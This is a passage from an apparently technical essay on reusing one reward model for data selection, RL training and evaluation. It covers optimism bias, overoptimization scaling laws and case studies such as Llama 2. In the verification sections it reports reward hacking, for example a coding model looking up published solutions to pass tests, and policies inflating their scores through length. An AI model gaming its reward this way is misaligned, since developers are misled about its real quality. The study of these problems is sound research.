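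Two sets of data meet this condition if their noise is independent, even if they come from the same source. Two scans of the same person can meet it because real effects will appear in both but each scan has its own noise. But putting alternate images from a single run into two sets does not make the sets independent, because noise carries over from one image to the next.

Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021), in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, object to the broader claim that using data more than once invalidates statistical inference. An ordinary t-test takes both the mean and the standard deviation from one sample, and it is valid because the t-distribution allows for this. In another of their examples, which does involve selection, a researcher tests whether population 1 has a higher mean than population 2, but only if sample 1 has the higher mean. If the populations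 have equal means, the usual 5% threshold of 1.64 standard errors gives a false positive in 10% of the tests the researcher runs. Raising the threshold to 1.96 brings this back to 5%.

A result that fails the independence condition can still be valid if the analysis accounts for the selection. Kriegeskorte and colleagues accept this in principle, but they knew of no imaging study that had modelled the effect of selection on its results. To do so, researchers must work out how the result is distributed after selection, which is easy for a choice between two samples and hard for an irregular region chosen from thousands of correlated voxels.

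### Criteria that cannot bias the result

Researchers can also avoid the problem by choosing a selection criterion that is unrelated to the noise in the result. *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses* (Bowman, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) studies this for electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp. Before comparing two conditions, a researcher has to decide which moment after the stimulus to examine. One option is to average the two conditions, find the peak, and test the difference between them at that moment. Noise that raises the voltage by the same amount in both conditions can move the peak, but it doesn't change the difference.

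This works only with the right kind of average. Suppose the conditions have $N_1$ and $N_2$ trials, with averages $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ and independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in every trial. If the researcher gives the two conditions equal weight,

$$\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\frac{\bar a + \bar b}{2},\; \bar a - \bar b\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{N_1} - \frac{1}{N_2}\right),$$

which is zero only if $N_1 = N_2$. With 10 trials in one condition and 90 in the other, the average of the 10 is much noisier, so the peak tends to fall where noise has raised the smaller condition. Pooling all $N = N_1 + N_2$ trials before averaging solves this:

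$$\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\frac{N_1 \bar a + N_2 \bar b}{N},\; \bar a - \bar b\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{N} - \frac{\sigma^2}{N} = 0.$$

Kriegeskorte and colleagues warned that unequal trial numbers could make apparently unrelated contrasts dependent. But in simulations by Bowman and colleagues, the pooled average produced no bias even when trials were split 10/90.

The method also makes good use of the data, because every trial contributes to the final test. In 40 simulated datasets with a real difference, it detected the difference in 25, compared with 14 for a standard method that searches the whole recording and corrects for the search. When the signals were also broken down by frequency, which enlarges the search, the method detected the difference in 32 datasets and the standard method in 12. But an effect with opposite signs in the two conditions can cancel out in the pooled average, so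 the method can miss it. Selection and test can also become dependent again if they use the same estimate of noise variance.

### From voxels to responses

None of these papers discusses reward models, so applying their conclusions to a training pipeline is an argument by analogy.

| Brain imaging | Training with a reward model |
|---|---|
| Voxel | Candidate response |
| True activation | True reward |
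| Selection contrast | Reward model's score |
| Measurement noise | Reward model's error |
| Region of interest | Responses kept, or the policy that favours them |
| Effect estimate in the region | Reported average reward |

Best-of-N closely matches this. Suppose the reward model gives each response a random but fixed score, unrelated to quality, with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 16 responses still scores 1.77 points above average, so the developer would report a large improvement when there is none, much as the classifier appeared to decode random numbers. A reward model that is partly right is more like the region-of-interest simulation, which found a really active region but exaggerated its response to A.

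The independence condition also carries over, since the optimism gap is zero when selection is independent of the error in the reported score. A developer who selects responses by their score and then reports that score is about as far from independence as possible, because the selection criterion and the result are the same number. The two contrasts in the region-of-interest simulation had a correlation of only 0.5.

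This also weakens the defence Lieberman and colleagues offered for brain imaging when it is applied to reward models. A properly corrected whole-brain test can show that some correlation exists, even if its reported size is too large. But a rise in proxy reward does not show that true reward has risen, because selection raises the score even when the score is pure error. The developer would have to show that the rise is larger than selection on error alone could produce.

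One possible way to estimate this is to adapt a check that Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend, which is to run the complete analysis on random data. A developer could randomly swap the winners and losers in the preference data, train a reward model on the result, and run the rest of the pipeline. The reward model would have learned nothing real about quality, so any rise in its score would be a sign of optimism. However, the swapping would also remove systematic errors, such as raters' shared preference for confident answers. Finding no rise would therefore not rule out a problem, and Kriegeskorte and colleagues give the same caution about their version.

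Criteria like the pooled average are less useful for choosing responses, because the developer wants the ones with high scores. They might help with choosing test prompts. Suppose a developer compares two policies on the prompts where their combined score is highest. If the errors in the two policies' scores are $e_1$ and $e_2$, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(e_1 + e_2,\; e_1 - e_2) = \mathrm{Var}(e_1) - \mathrm{Var}(e_2).$$

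The errors in the sum and the difference are uncorrelated if the two policies' errors have the same variance. There is little reason to expect equal variances if the developer has optimized only one policy against the reward model.

Selection can mislead even with a perfect reward model. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) describes researchers who group neurons by their activity before a treatment and then compare how the groups change. Some neurons in the low group were low only by chance, so their activity would tend to rise without any treatment. A developer makes the same mistake by picking the prompts where the starting policy's responses scored worst and reporting the improvement on those. New responses from the unchanged starting policy would usually score better on those prompts too.

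### Where the parallel breaks

A neuroscientist can scan the same person again. Real activity will tend to reappear while the noise changes, which is why independent data solve most of the problems above. But a standard reward model makes the same error every time it scores the same response. The closest equivalent to a second scan is a new human judgement, because even a reward model trained on fresh comparisons is likely to reproduce any systematic error, which would then look like a real effect.

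The critique of double dipping is mainly about noise, but brain imaging can also have repeatable errors. Devezer and colleagues simulated a regression in which the researcher ignores measurement error, and found that replications could produce nearly identical estimates that were far from the truth.

A reward model's errors also average out less easily. If noise is independent from one scan to the next, averaging over more scans reduces it. A reward model that overrates long answers may do so on every prompt, so testing a wordy policy on 10,000 prompts instead of 100 would only give a more precise estimate of an inflated score.

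The largest difference is that developers optimize policies as well as selecting outputs. In neuroimaging, the set of voxels is fixed before anyone selects from it. Kriegeskorte and colleagues treat weighting as a continuous form of selection, so their account can cover a policy that makes some of the starting policy's responses more common. Reinforcement learning is harder to fit into that account because each update changes which responses the reward model scores next, leaving no fixed number of candidates to correct for. After thousands of updates, the policy may favour responses that the starting policy would almost never have produced.

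The distortion may also be larger. Kriegeskorte and colleagues expect more of it when researchers choose among more voxels or fit a more flexible model, and less when they impose a constraint, such as requiring the selected voxels to be adjacent. A policy with billions of adjustable weights is far more flexible than a region of interest. The KL penalty is a similar, though imperfect, constraint.

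Finally, a circular analysis leaves the brain it describes unchanged. Vul and colleagues could urge researchers to reanalyse their stored scans and publish corrected figures, which in most cases would have repaired the original paper. In a training pipeline, the reward model's errors affect the policy itself, so correcting the reported score does not fix the policy.

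## Selecting training data and then optimizing with the same reward model

When a developer selects fine-tuning data with a reward model and then uses the same model as the reward, reinforcement learning starts from a policy that already tends to produce responses the reward model overrates, and makes those responses even more likely. It is hard to know how common this is because, as Lambert points out, papers give little detail about how developers choose a reward model for selecting data, or where selection fits into the order of training.

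### What selection does to the training data

The most direct method is to fine-tune on best-of-N winners, also called rejection sampling. If fine-tuning worked perfectly, the new policy would give on its first try what the old policy gave as the best of N, including any responses the reward model overrated.

The result depends on which reward model ranks the samples. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compared an ordinary reward model with one made more pessimistic by adversarial training. Each was used to train policies by rejection sampling on a dataset of film reviews. With 16 samples per prompt, the pessimistic model's policy beat human-written text 38.2% of the time, compared with 28.4% for the ordinary model's. With 128 samples, the figures were 36.8% and 34.2%, so the advantage shrank from 9.8 to 2.6 percentage points.

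A developer can instead keep every example that scores above a threshold. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes using a language model judge to score demonstrations for helpfulness and safety, then discarding those with low scores. Demonstrations can come from people or other language models, so training on the filtered set may pull the policy towards text quite unlike its own. Using a single threshold for all prompts also changes the mix of prompts, because a prompt is dropped if none of its responses scores high enough.

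The table applies both methods to the earlier example, in which true reward and error are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. Here each prompt has its own threshold. Keeping a fraction $q$ of the responses moves the policy by a KL divergence of $\log(1/q)$.

| Selection rule | KL from starting policy | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the top half | 0.69 | 1.13 | 0.56 |
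| Best of 4 | 0.64 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| Keep the top tenth | 2.30 | 2.48 | 1.24 |
| Best of 16 | 1.84 | 2.50 | 1.25 |

Half of the gain in score is reward-model error under every selection rule. Best-of-16 raises the score about as much as keeping the top tenth of samples, but it moves the policy less because it has no hard cut-off.

A reward model can also label or filter the preference pairs used in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model in the training loop. If the labels follow the reward model's Bradley–Terry probabilities, the ideal DPO policy is the one that KL-penalized reinforcement learning against that reward model would reach, so training on those labels is another way of optimizing against the same scores.

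Requiring a minimum difference in score makes the labels more reliable. In the example, the lower-scoring response is better 31% of the time when two responses score 1 point apart, but only 7% of the time when they score 3 points apart. However, on average half of the 3-point difference is still error, so a training method that uses the size of the margin will learn a margin that is too large.

A score can also filter pairs that already have labels. *AutoRule* (2025), for example, trains only on pairs whose chosen response has the higher score. When the labels come from people and the scores come from a reward model, this kind of filter removes some careless labels. It also removes the pairs that the raters labeled correctly and the reward model scored wrongly, which are the pairs that could have corrected the reward model.

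### Choosing prompts

Choosing prompts changes how often each prompt appears in training, but cannot by itself make the policy favour overrated responses to a given prompt. It can still affect the optimism gap, because a reward model may be accurate on some prompts and easy to exploit on others.

*EmbodiedMind* (2026) sorts training examples by sampling several answers to each. An example is easy if every answer is correct, hard if none is, and uncertain otherwise. The developers fine-tune on the uncertain examples and a limited share of the easy ones. They leave out the hard ones, which they consider too far beyond the model's current ability.

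Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, preferred the prompts with the lowest scores. Adding five million new prompts to an existing one million had not improved their policy, so they examined scores from a generative reward model that compared the policy's responses with reference responses. For tasks without a known answer, a Bradley–Terry reward model had picked the reference as the best of N responses. About 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, which should have meant that the policy's response was better than the reference. But when the researchers read the responses, many of the high-scoring ones were worse than the reference, and this problem was more frequent and more severe at higher scores.

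They therefore normalized scores within each subject area and kept only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts. This selection, combined with a schedule that put coding and mathematics first, raised performance by 1.1 points over ordinary PPO. They picked the best checkpoint using the same test set they used for evaluation, so some of that gain may come from choosing a checkpoint that scored well by chance.

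A prompt can score low because it is faulty rather than usefully difficult. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) found that coding tasks a model never solved in repeated attempts were much more likely than other tasks to have unclear instructions or tests that did not match the instructions. Keeping the lowest-scoring prompts can therefore fill the training set with faulty ones unless the developer checks them separately.

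### Selection is already optimization

Fine-tuning on responses selected by a reward model optimizes the policy against that reward model, even though it may look like data cleaning. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a policy to reproduce the best-of-4 distribution exactly, then draws four responses from the new policy and keeps the one the same reward model scores highest. Each of those four is equivalent to the best of four from the original policy, so the final response is equivalent to the best of 16. Each stage has a KL divergence of 0.64 from the one before, but the total divergence from the original policy is 1.84, more than the sum of the two.

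The same thing happens with KL-penalized training. Suppose selection multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to $e^{a\hat r}$, and reinforcement learning then multiplies the result by a factor proportional to $e^{b\hat r}$, where $b = 1/\tau$. The exponents add:

$$\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\, e^{a\hat r}, \qquad \pi_2 \propto \pi_1\, e^{b\hat r} \;\propto\; \pi_0\, e^{(a+b)\hat r}.$$

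A single stage of strength $a+b$ would have produced the same final policy. Best-of-N and thresholds don't reweight responses exactly exponentially, but the formula makes the arithmetic easy.

In the normal example, scores start with mean 0 and variance $\sigma_s^2 = 2$. Multiplying a normal distribution by $e^{a\hat r}$ moves its mean up by $a\sigma_s^2$ and leaves its variance unchanged. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with equal variance is the squared distance between their means divided by $2\sigma_s^2$. The divergence from the starting policy is therefore

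$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_2\,\|\,\pi_0) = \frac{(a+b)^2\sigma_s^2}{2}.$$

With $a = b = 1$, the two stages look like this:

| Policy | Average score | Average true reward | KL from previous stage | KL from starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| After selection | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Each stage produces a divergence of 1, but the total is 4 because the square roots add, not the divergences. A developer who measures only from the filtered checkpoint sees a quarter of the total divergence and half of the optimism gap, which is 1 after selection and 2 after optimization.

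The reference policy in the KL penalty matters for the same reason. If the penalty measures distance from the filtered checkpoint, it leaves out the change made by selection. If it measures distance from the original policy, the optimum is $\pi_0 e^{b\hat r}$ wherever training begins, and selection only makes training start closer to it. With $b = 1$, the filtered policy in the example is already at that optimum, so reinforcement learning would not change it.

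Selection can also be a large part of the total. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained a language model to answer questions by searching the web. Raters preferred the best of 64 answers from the starting policy, as ranked by a reward model, to a single answer from that policy 68% of the time. They preferred answers from a policy trained by reinforcement learning against the same reward model to the starting policy's answers only 58% of the time. Shen and colleagues similarly found that their reinforcement learning did only about as well as sampling five responses from the fine-tuned model and keeping the top-ranked one.

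### When a growing gap becomes a fall

In the example, where errors are independent and normal, reusing a reward model makes the score increasingly misleading but never makes the policy worse. True reward can fall only if responses with very high scores are worse on average than responses with moderately high scores. Heavy-tailed errors can cause this, as can errors that grow larger or more one-sided as the policy moves away from the responses on which the reward model was accurate.

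Length is a common example. If longer answers are better throughout the training comparisons, the reward model can learn to favour length, and the policy can then produce answers far longer than any rater would want. Liu and colleagues describe the general problem as decision-making with a misspecified model. A reward model may predict existing labels well but be unreliable on the responses that optimization produces.

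Using the reward model twice makes high-scoring responses much more common. In the example, only about 1 in 430 responses from the starting policy scores above 4. After selection, about 1 in 13 does, and after reinforcement learning, half do. If the reward model's training comparisons came from the starting policy, they included almost no responses like those that are now typical.

Staying close to the starting policy doesn't fully prevent this. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) considers a preference dataset with many examples of a good response and very few of a bad one. The few comparisons that include the bad response may make it look good by chance, and the paper proves that the trained policy can then be poor even if it diverges little from the starting policy.

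### The 2022 overoptimization experiments

The standard measurements of this fall come from Gao and colleagues, whose models were small compared with current ones. They needed far more human judgements than they could afford, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard instead. This model scored 100,000 pairs of responses, and the higher-scoring response in each pair was labelled as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each one, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

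With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Each method has its own $\alpha$, which describes how much true reward the policy gains early on, and $\beta$, which describes how quickly further optimization erodes that gain. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the reinforcement learning curve at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

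They attributed $\beta$ mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. Ordinary noise, as in the normal model, would instead make $\alpha$ lower than the proxy score suggests.

These curves show how a second stage could produce no net gain in true reward. Suppose selection and further optimization each move the policy by $d = 1$, and the best-of-N formula has the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1/3$. True reward rises by 0.67 during selection. The total gain peaks at 0.75 halfway through the second stage and is back at 0.67 by the end, although the second stage's measured KL divergence is only 1 and the proxy score has probably kept rising.

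The sum assumes that distances $d$ add across stages, as they do in the normal example. Gao and colleagues make the same assumption when they analyse repeated training. But they found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for a given change in gold reward, so a developer can't simply add the KL from the two methods. The methods looked much more similar when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward. The rise in proxy score since the original policy may therefore be a better measure of total optimization in a mixed pipeline.

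Optimizing against larger reward models produced higher gold scores that declined more slowly. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons gave a substantially better result, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference. Larger policies gained less from optimization, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was similar to that of smaller policies, and their gold scores peaked at about the same KL divergence. A KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not raise the gold score at a given KL divergence, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

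In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) changed the earlier design by using open models and flipping 25% of the gold labels to imitate disagreement between raters. They still saw overoptimization with single reward models. They then trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and scored each response by either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Both rules eliminated overoptimization for best-of-N with up to 12,500 samples. For PPO, they also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01. Preventing overoptimization in PPO with a single reward model took a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

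*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward. Replacing PPO with DPO therefore doesn't prevent overoptimization. Penalizing length didn't prevent it either and may have made it worse.

### Llama 2

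Meta's 2023 model Llama 2-Chat is a well-documented case of reinforcement learning applied after data selection. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes five successive versions. Meta's team used only rejection sampling up to the fourth version. After that, they fine-tuned on the selected responses and then ran PPO from the resulting checkpoint.

Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, using more than 1.4 million of its own comparisons as well as public datasets. For rejection sampling, the largest model generated several responses to each prompt, and the developers kept the one their best reward model at the time scored highest. They trained the smaller models on these responses. In PPO, the reward came from the safety model if the prompt carried a safety tag or the response had a safety score below 0.15, and from the helpfulness model otherwise.

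The paper doesn't specify which version of the reward models was used at each stage. New comparisons arrived every week, so PPO may have used a later version than the preceding rejection sampling. But the comparisons accumulated, so a newer reward model would have been trained on most of the same data and would share much of the older one's estimation error. The paper also says only that the KL penalty measured distance from "the original policy". If that was the rejection-sampled checkpoint, the penalty didn't count the optimization already done through rejection sampling.

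Selection had at least one unintended effect. The third version learned only from the second version's responses and became worse at writing rhyming poems, a loss that was not visible in a high average score. The developers fixed this by adding the best responses from all earlier versions to the training data.

Touvron and colleagues knew that a reward model can stop being a good measure once it becomes a target, so they also scored their policies with a more general reward model trained on public preference data. Its scores did not diverge from those of their own reward models, but the check was only partly independent because their models had also learned from public data. With GPT-4 as the judge, Llama 2-Chat had a smaller advantage over ChatGPT than with Meta's reward models, but the latest version's win rate was still above 60%. Human raters also compared responses to about 4,000 prompts.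 The largest model won 36% of its comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%, so it won about 53% of those that were not ties. The GPT-4 and human evaluations used different prompts, so the gap between 60% and 53% does not reliably measure how much GPT-4 overrated the model. Still, the human results suggest that two stages of optimization had not ruined the policy.

### Pipelines from 2025 and 2026

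*Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that answers questions about images and video. Its developers trained a reward model "for data filtering and reinforcement learning training". They used its scores, along with human annotations, to build pairs of good and bad responses for preference training. They also used the reward model to update the training data and to provide rewards.

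To counter the reward model's systematic preference for length, they trained it further, after its main training, on pairs in which the better response was the shorter one. They also later removed pairs with very large differences in length. When several stages use the same reward model, both a correction like this and any error they missed would affect all of them.

*The Verification Horizon* reuses a language model judge that was not trained on a dedicated set of preference comparisons. The judge rates web pages written by a coding model. When the judge was given only source code and screenshots, reinforcement learning led the coding model to write longer and longer code, which inflated the score. The team then built a version that clicks, scrolls and types in a live browser and rates what happens. Using this version as the reward led to better test scores without the same growth in code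 length.

The team also used this judge to select the best of four responses for fine-tuning, which raised a human evaluation score from 78 to 84, and later included it in the full training of a larger model. The human evaluation shows that selection with the judge improved the model, but not how much the policy then gained or lost when reinforcement learning used the judge again.

Some pipelines select data with one signal and optimize with another. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommendation system trained with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning at the same time. For fine-tuning, the developers discard the half of viewing sessions with the shortest play time. For reinforcement learning, they use a learned reward model. The filter relies on user behavior, so errors in the reward model don't affect it directly.

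*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model for robots and other physical agents, reuses a reward that is mostly a set of rules. If the task is to draw a box around an object, for example, the reward is the overlap between the model's box and the correct one. A first round of reinforcement learning with these rules produces a model that reasons well. That model generates four solutions to each question in a large set, and the developers keep those that pass the same rules. They fine-tune on about one million of the solutions they kept and then run reinforcement learning with the rules again.

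Reusing a correct check does no harm under the earlier covariance formula, because when the error is zero, the proxy and true reward rise together however often the developer applies the check. But a correct final answer can follow from bad reasoning or a lucky guess, so the developers also had a language model assess the reasoning and favoured questions on which several solutions agreed. For open-ended questions without a reliable rule, they used a language model judge instead, so the usual concerns about reuse apply there.

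They also fine-tuned a fresh copy of the pre-trained model rather than the one that had gone through reinforcement learning, whose responses had become too narrow. This resets the weights but doesn't undo the optimization, because the fresh copy learns from responses the optimized model wrote.

Program checks can have exploitable errors too. In *The Verification Horizon*, a coding model trained on test results learned shortcuts such as looking up the published solution. Across three benchmarks, an average of 28.6% of its attempts passed the tests while showing such suspicious behaviour. When the team penalized this behaviour during training, that share fell to 0.6%, and the share of attempts that passed without it rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. Filtering data with the original tests would have selected for the same shortcuts. A pipeline needs a check that is accurate on the responses that optimization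 produces, and using rules does not guarantee that accuracy.

### The case for reuse

A developer with a limited number of comparisons may prefer one good reward model to two weaker ones. Nakano and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points. Halving the data might therefore reduce accuracy only slightly when comparisons are plentiful, but Gao and colleagues show that it could make the reward models much worse near the minimum of about 2,000 comparisons.

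Using one reward model also keeps the objective consistent. If one model gives higher scores to detailed answers and another to brief ones, reinforcement learning may undo the effect of selection. With a single model, selection and reinforcement learning amount to one longer stage of optimization. A developer who measures the total change from the original policy can then stop at the same point as someone who used reinforcement learning alone, so reuse need not cause more overoptimization.

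Selection can also speed up reinforcement learning by starting it from a policy that already produces some good responses. *TailSFT* (2026) fine-tuned some models on filtered data and others on unfiltered data, then trained both with reinforcement learning on programming problems. The models fine-tuned on filtered data were more accurate after reinforcement learning, and in some settings their reward rose up to about 2.5 times as fast early in training. Because unit tests supplied the reward, this result supports filtering in general but not the reuse of a learned reward model.

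The head start from selection doesn't always last. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trained a model to write research reports, sampled two to four attempts per prompt and filtered them with criteria that mirrored its later reward. Fine-tuning on the remaining attempts improved the model. But reinforcement learning produced a better model when it started from the original checkpoint, so the final run skipped the selection stage. Selection may have made the responses less varied, leaving fewer alternatives to explore during reinforcement learning. The gains from selection may also have been ones that reinforcement learning would have produced anyway.

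### Same or different reward models

In the normal example, suppose a second reward model is as accurate as the first but has independent errors, and the developer selects with one and optimizes with the other, with $a = b = 1$ as before. True reward still rises by 2, because both stages favour good responses. But each model's errors influence only one stage, so the second model's score is less inflated. Its score rises by 3 instead of 4, and the total KL divergence is also 3 instead of 4. If the developer strengthened both stages until the KL divergence reached 4, true reward would rise by 2.31. These figures are a best case, since two real reward models are likely to share some of their errors.

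Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests this directly. Such an experiment would need two reward models of equal accuracy. Both arms would use the first model for reinforcement learning, but one arm would select its training data with the first model and the other with the second. Both arms would also have to end at the same distance from the original policy, because otherwise a difference in total optimization could look like an effect of reuse. People, or a gold model unrelated to either reward model, would judge the results.

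The closest evidence is from Nakano and colleagues, who applied best-of-N to a policy they had already trained by reinforcement learning. Here selection came after training rather than before, but the order makes no difference in the exponential model. The combination was hardly better than best-of-N alone. They suggest this may be because both methods optimized against the same reward model, which is easy to overoptimize, or because reinforcement learning made the answers less varied, so best-of-N had less to choose from. The experiment didn't include a second reward model, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

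*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) provides some contrary evidence. The researchers relied on a single reward model while improving the training responses between rounds of DPO, and they found no consistent sign that the policy had exploited it. Scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge stayed roughly stable, and truthfulness did not decline systematically. The updated responses did help, since leaving them unchanged led to a lower win rate on unfamiliar prompts. But a policy could become wordy or overconfident without scoring lower on a mathematics test, so stable benchmark scores are weak evidence about the errors a preference reward model is most likely to have.

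## Evaluating a policy with the reward model that shaped it

Developers usually test a policy on data held out from training, most often a set of prompts. How independent the resulting score is depends on what is new in the test, which may be the prompts, the responses, the draws of a noisy score, or the scoring model.

### What each kind of holding out removes

Testing on new prompts excludes gains from memorized answers, but not gains from reward model errors that apply across prompts. If the reward model overrates one wrong answer to one training question, reinforcement learning can teach the policy to give that answer, which raises its score only on that question. But if the reward model adds half a point to any answer with a bulleted list, and the policy has learned to write lists everywhere, its answers to new prompts get the extra half point too.

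Drawing new scores removes only scoring noise, as in the earlier example of judging a best-of-16 winner twice. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) reports comparisons decided by the mean of five judge scores per response. Averaging makes the judge more reliable but not more valid. A reliable measure gives consistent results when repeated, and a valid one reflects the concept it is meant to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) applies these terms from social science to language model judges and argues that research on such judges has concentrated on reliability.

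| What is new in the test | Error it removes | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Gains specific to the training prompts | Errors the reward model makes on all prompts |
| Responses | Luck in which responses the policy produced | The policy's learned tendency to write overrated responses |
| Draws of the score | Scoring noise | Estimation and systematic error |
| Reward model trained on other comparisons | The first model's estimation error | Systematic error that both models share |
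| Human judges | Reward-model error | The judges' own biases and inconsistencies |

Only a different reward model or human judges can expose an error built into the first reward model. Human judgements must also be used with care. Chehbouni and colleagues examined three papers that compared language model judges with the same human ratings of summaries, and only one gave its judge the raters' definition of fluency.

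### New prompts, same reward model

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) presents QRPO, a training method that replaces each raw score with a quantile, the share of the starting policy's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. The paper compares QRPO with DPO and two similar methods, SimPO and REBEL. Its chat experiments use one public reward model, ArmoRM, at nearly every stage. ArmoRM provides the rewards for two of the methods and most of the preference labels for the other two. It had already been used to pick the best and worst of five responses for one of the datasets. The experiments then use it to choose the checkpoint and score the final policy.

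The researchers kept 2,000 prompts per chat dataset out of training and divided them in half. For each combination of method, model and dataset, they compared 270 checkpoints (five from each of 54 training runs) on one half and reported the winner's score on the other. The reported score therefore excludes any advantage the winner had because the validation prompts happened to suit it, but still includes any advantage from errors that ArmoRM makes on both halves.

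One known error was that ArmoRM still favoured longer answers when responses differed from those it was trained on, although its training was meant to remove that preference. A second score is meant to correct for this. It is computed by fitting a line, for each trained policy, that relates ArmoRM's score to answer length, both measured against the starting policy's answer to the same prompt, and then subtracting the part that length predicts. This method works for an error that is already known and roughly linear.

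AlpacaEval 2 provided an outside check, using a GPT-4 model to compare a policy's answers to 805 questions with those of a reference model. All four methods beat the starting policies on both AlpacaEval 2 and ArmoRM's score, so the gains were not due solely to errors in ArmoRM's scoring. The two measures did not always rank the methods in the same order.

*Rufus-Air* tracks the score from its training reward model, one of the open Skywork-Reward-V2 series, on held-out prompts from the Arena-Hard v2 benchmark. The team released the checkpoint from iteration 29 and separately reported its Arena-Hard win rates, which rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The win rates use the same prompts as the tracked score but a different measure, whereas QRPO applies one measure to separate validation and test prompts. If the tracked score guided the choice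 of iteration 29, the win rates come from prompts that had already influenced that choice. They are still better evidence of improvement than the tracked score, because they use a different measure from the one that training maximized.

*Rufus-Air* separated evaluation from training more fully in an earlier stage, which trained the model to search the web. A 32-billion-parameter model judged the training answers because it had to score 512 attempts at every step, but it sometimes gave the same answer different grades. A stronger, independent judge graded the evaluation answers, and the policy had to use a search engine it had never used in training.

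### Choosing a checkpoint is another selection

A developer who keeps the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward again favors errors that raise the reward model's scores. For example, suppose there are 20 checkpoints whose true average reward has a standard deviation of 0.10. If the reward model's average error adds variation of another 0.10 and luck with the validation prompts adds 0.05, all independent and normal, the selected checkpoint scores on average about 0.28 above the mean. Roughly 0.125 of that gain is true reward, 0.125 is reward-model error and 0.03 is luck with the prompts. Scoring the selected checkpoint on fresh prompts, as Matrenok and colleagues did, removes only the 0.03 due to luck.

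Checkpoints from a single run are usually a worse case than this, because reward-model error tends to grow during training, so a late checkpoint gets the highest proxy score. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini grading each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the model's answers on a separate medical benchmark. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. The training judge's score kept rising, to 72%, and the gap widened from 29 to 44 points. A developer who relied on the training judge would choose step 600 over step 240 and lose about 3 points on the stronger judge's score.

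The creative-writing policy of Raychev and colleagues followed the same pattern. It fell from 803 to 501 on the gold model's scale while its rating from its own training judge rose from 1,808 to 1,971.

Some developers deliberately choose a checkpoint other than the top-scoring one. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that, in reinforcement learning against a language model judge, the team kept step 20 to limit drift, although the judge scored another checkpoint highest. A developer could instead use the stronger gold judge to choose the checkpoint. This gives a better checkpoint, but the highest of 30 gold scores will be somewhat too high because it was selected for being the highest. The developer would need to score the checkpoint on fresh prompts before reporting a result, and use a third evaluator to check for errors in the gold judge.

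### How two policies change places

Suppose policy A's answers have an average quality of 0.8 and contain 2 bullet points each, and policy B's have an average quality of 0.5 and contain 8 each. One reward model scores an answer by adding 0.10 to its quality for every bullet point, and another adds 0.02.

| Policy | True reward | Score with a bonus of 0.10 | Score with a bonus of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
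| A | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| B | 0.50 | 1.30 | 0.66 |

B scores higher than A under the first reward model and lower under the second. Without the bonus for bullet points, B is 0.3 worse than A, but it has 6 more bullet points. The two therefore tie when the bonus is 0.05 per bullet point, and B leads when the bonus is larger.

Yang and colleagues scored the same responses to the same questions with both the judge used in training and a stronger judge. To reduce overoptimization, they left out a random part of the grading criteria at each training step. On science questions, averaged over steps 400 to 600, their figures imply that the training judge gave the ordinary policy 87.6% and the policy trained with half the criteria missing 86.9%. The stronger judge gave them 50.4% and 57.4%. With only the training judge's scores, the remedy would have looked slightly harmful, even though it raised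 the stronger judge's score by 7 points.

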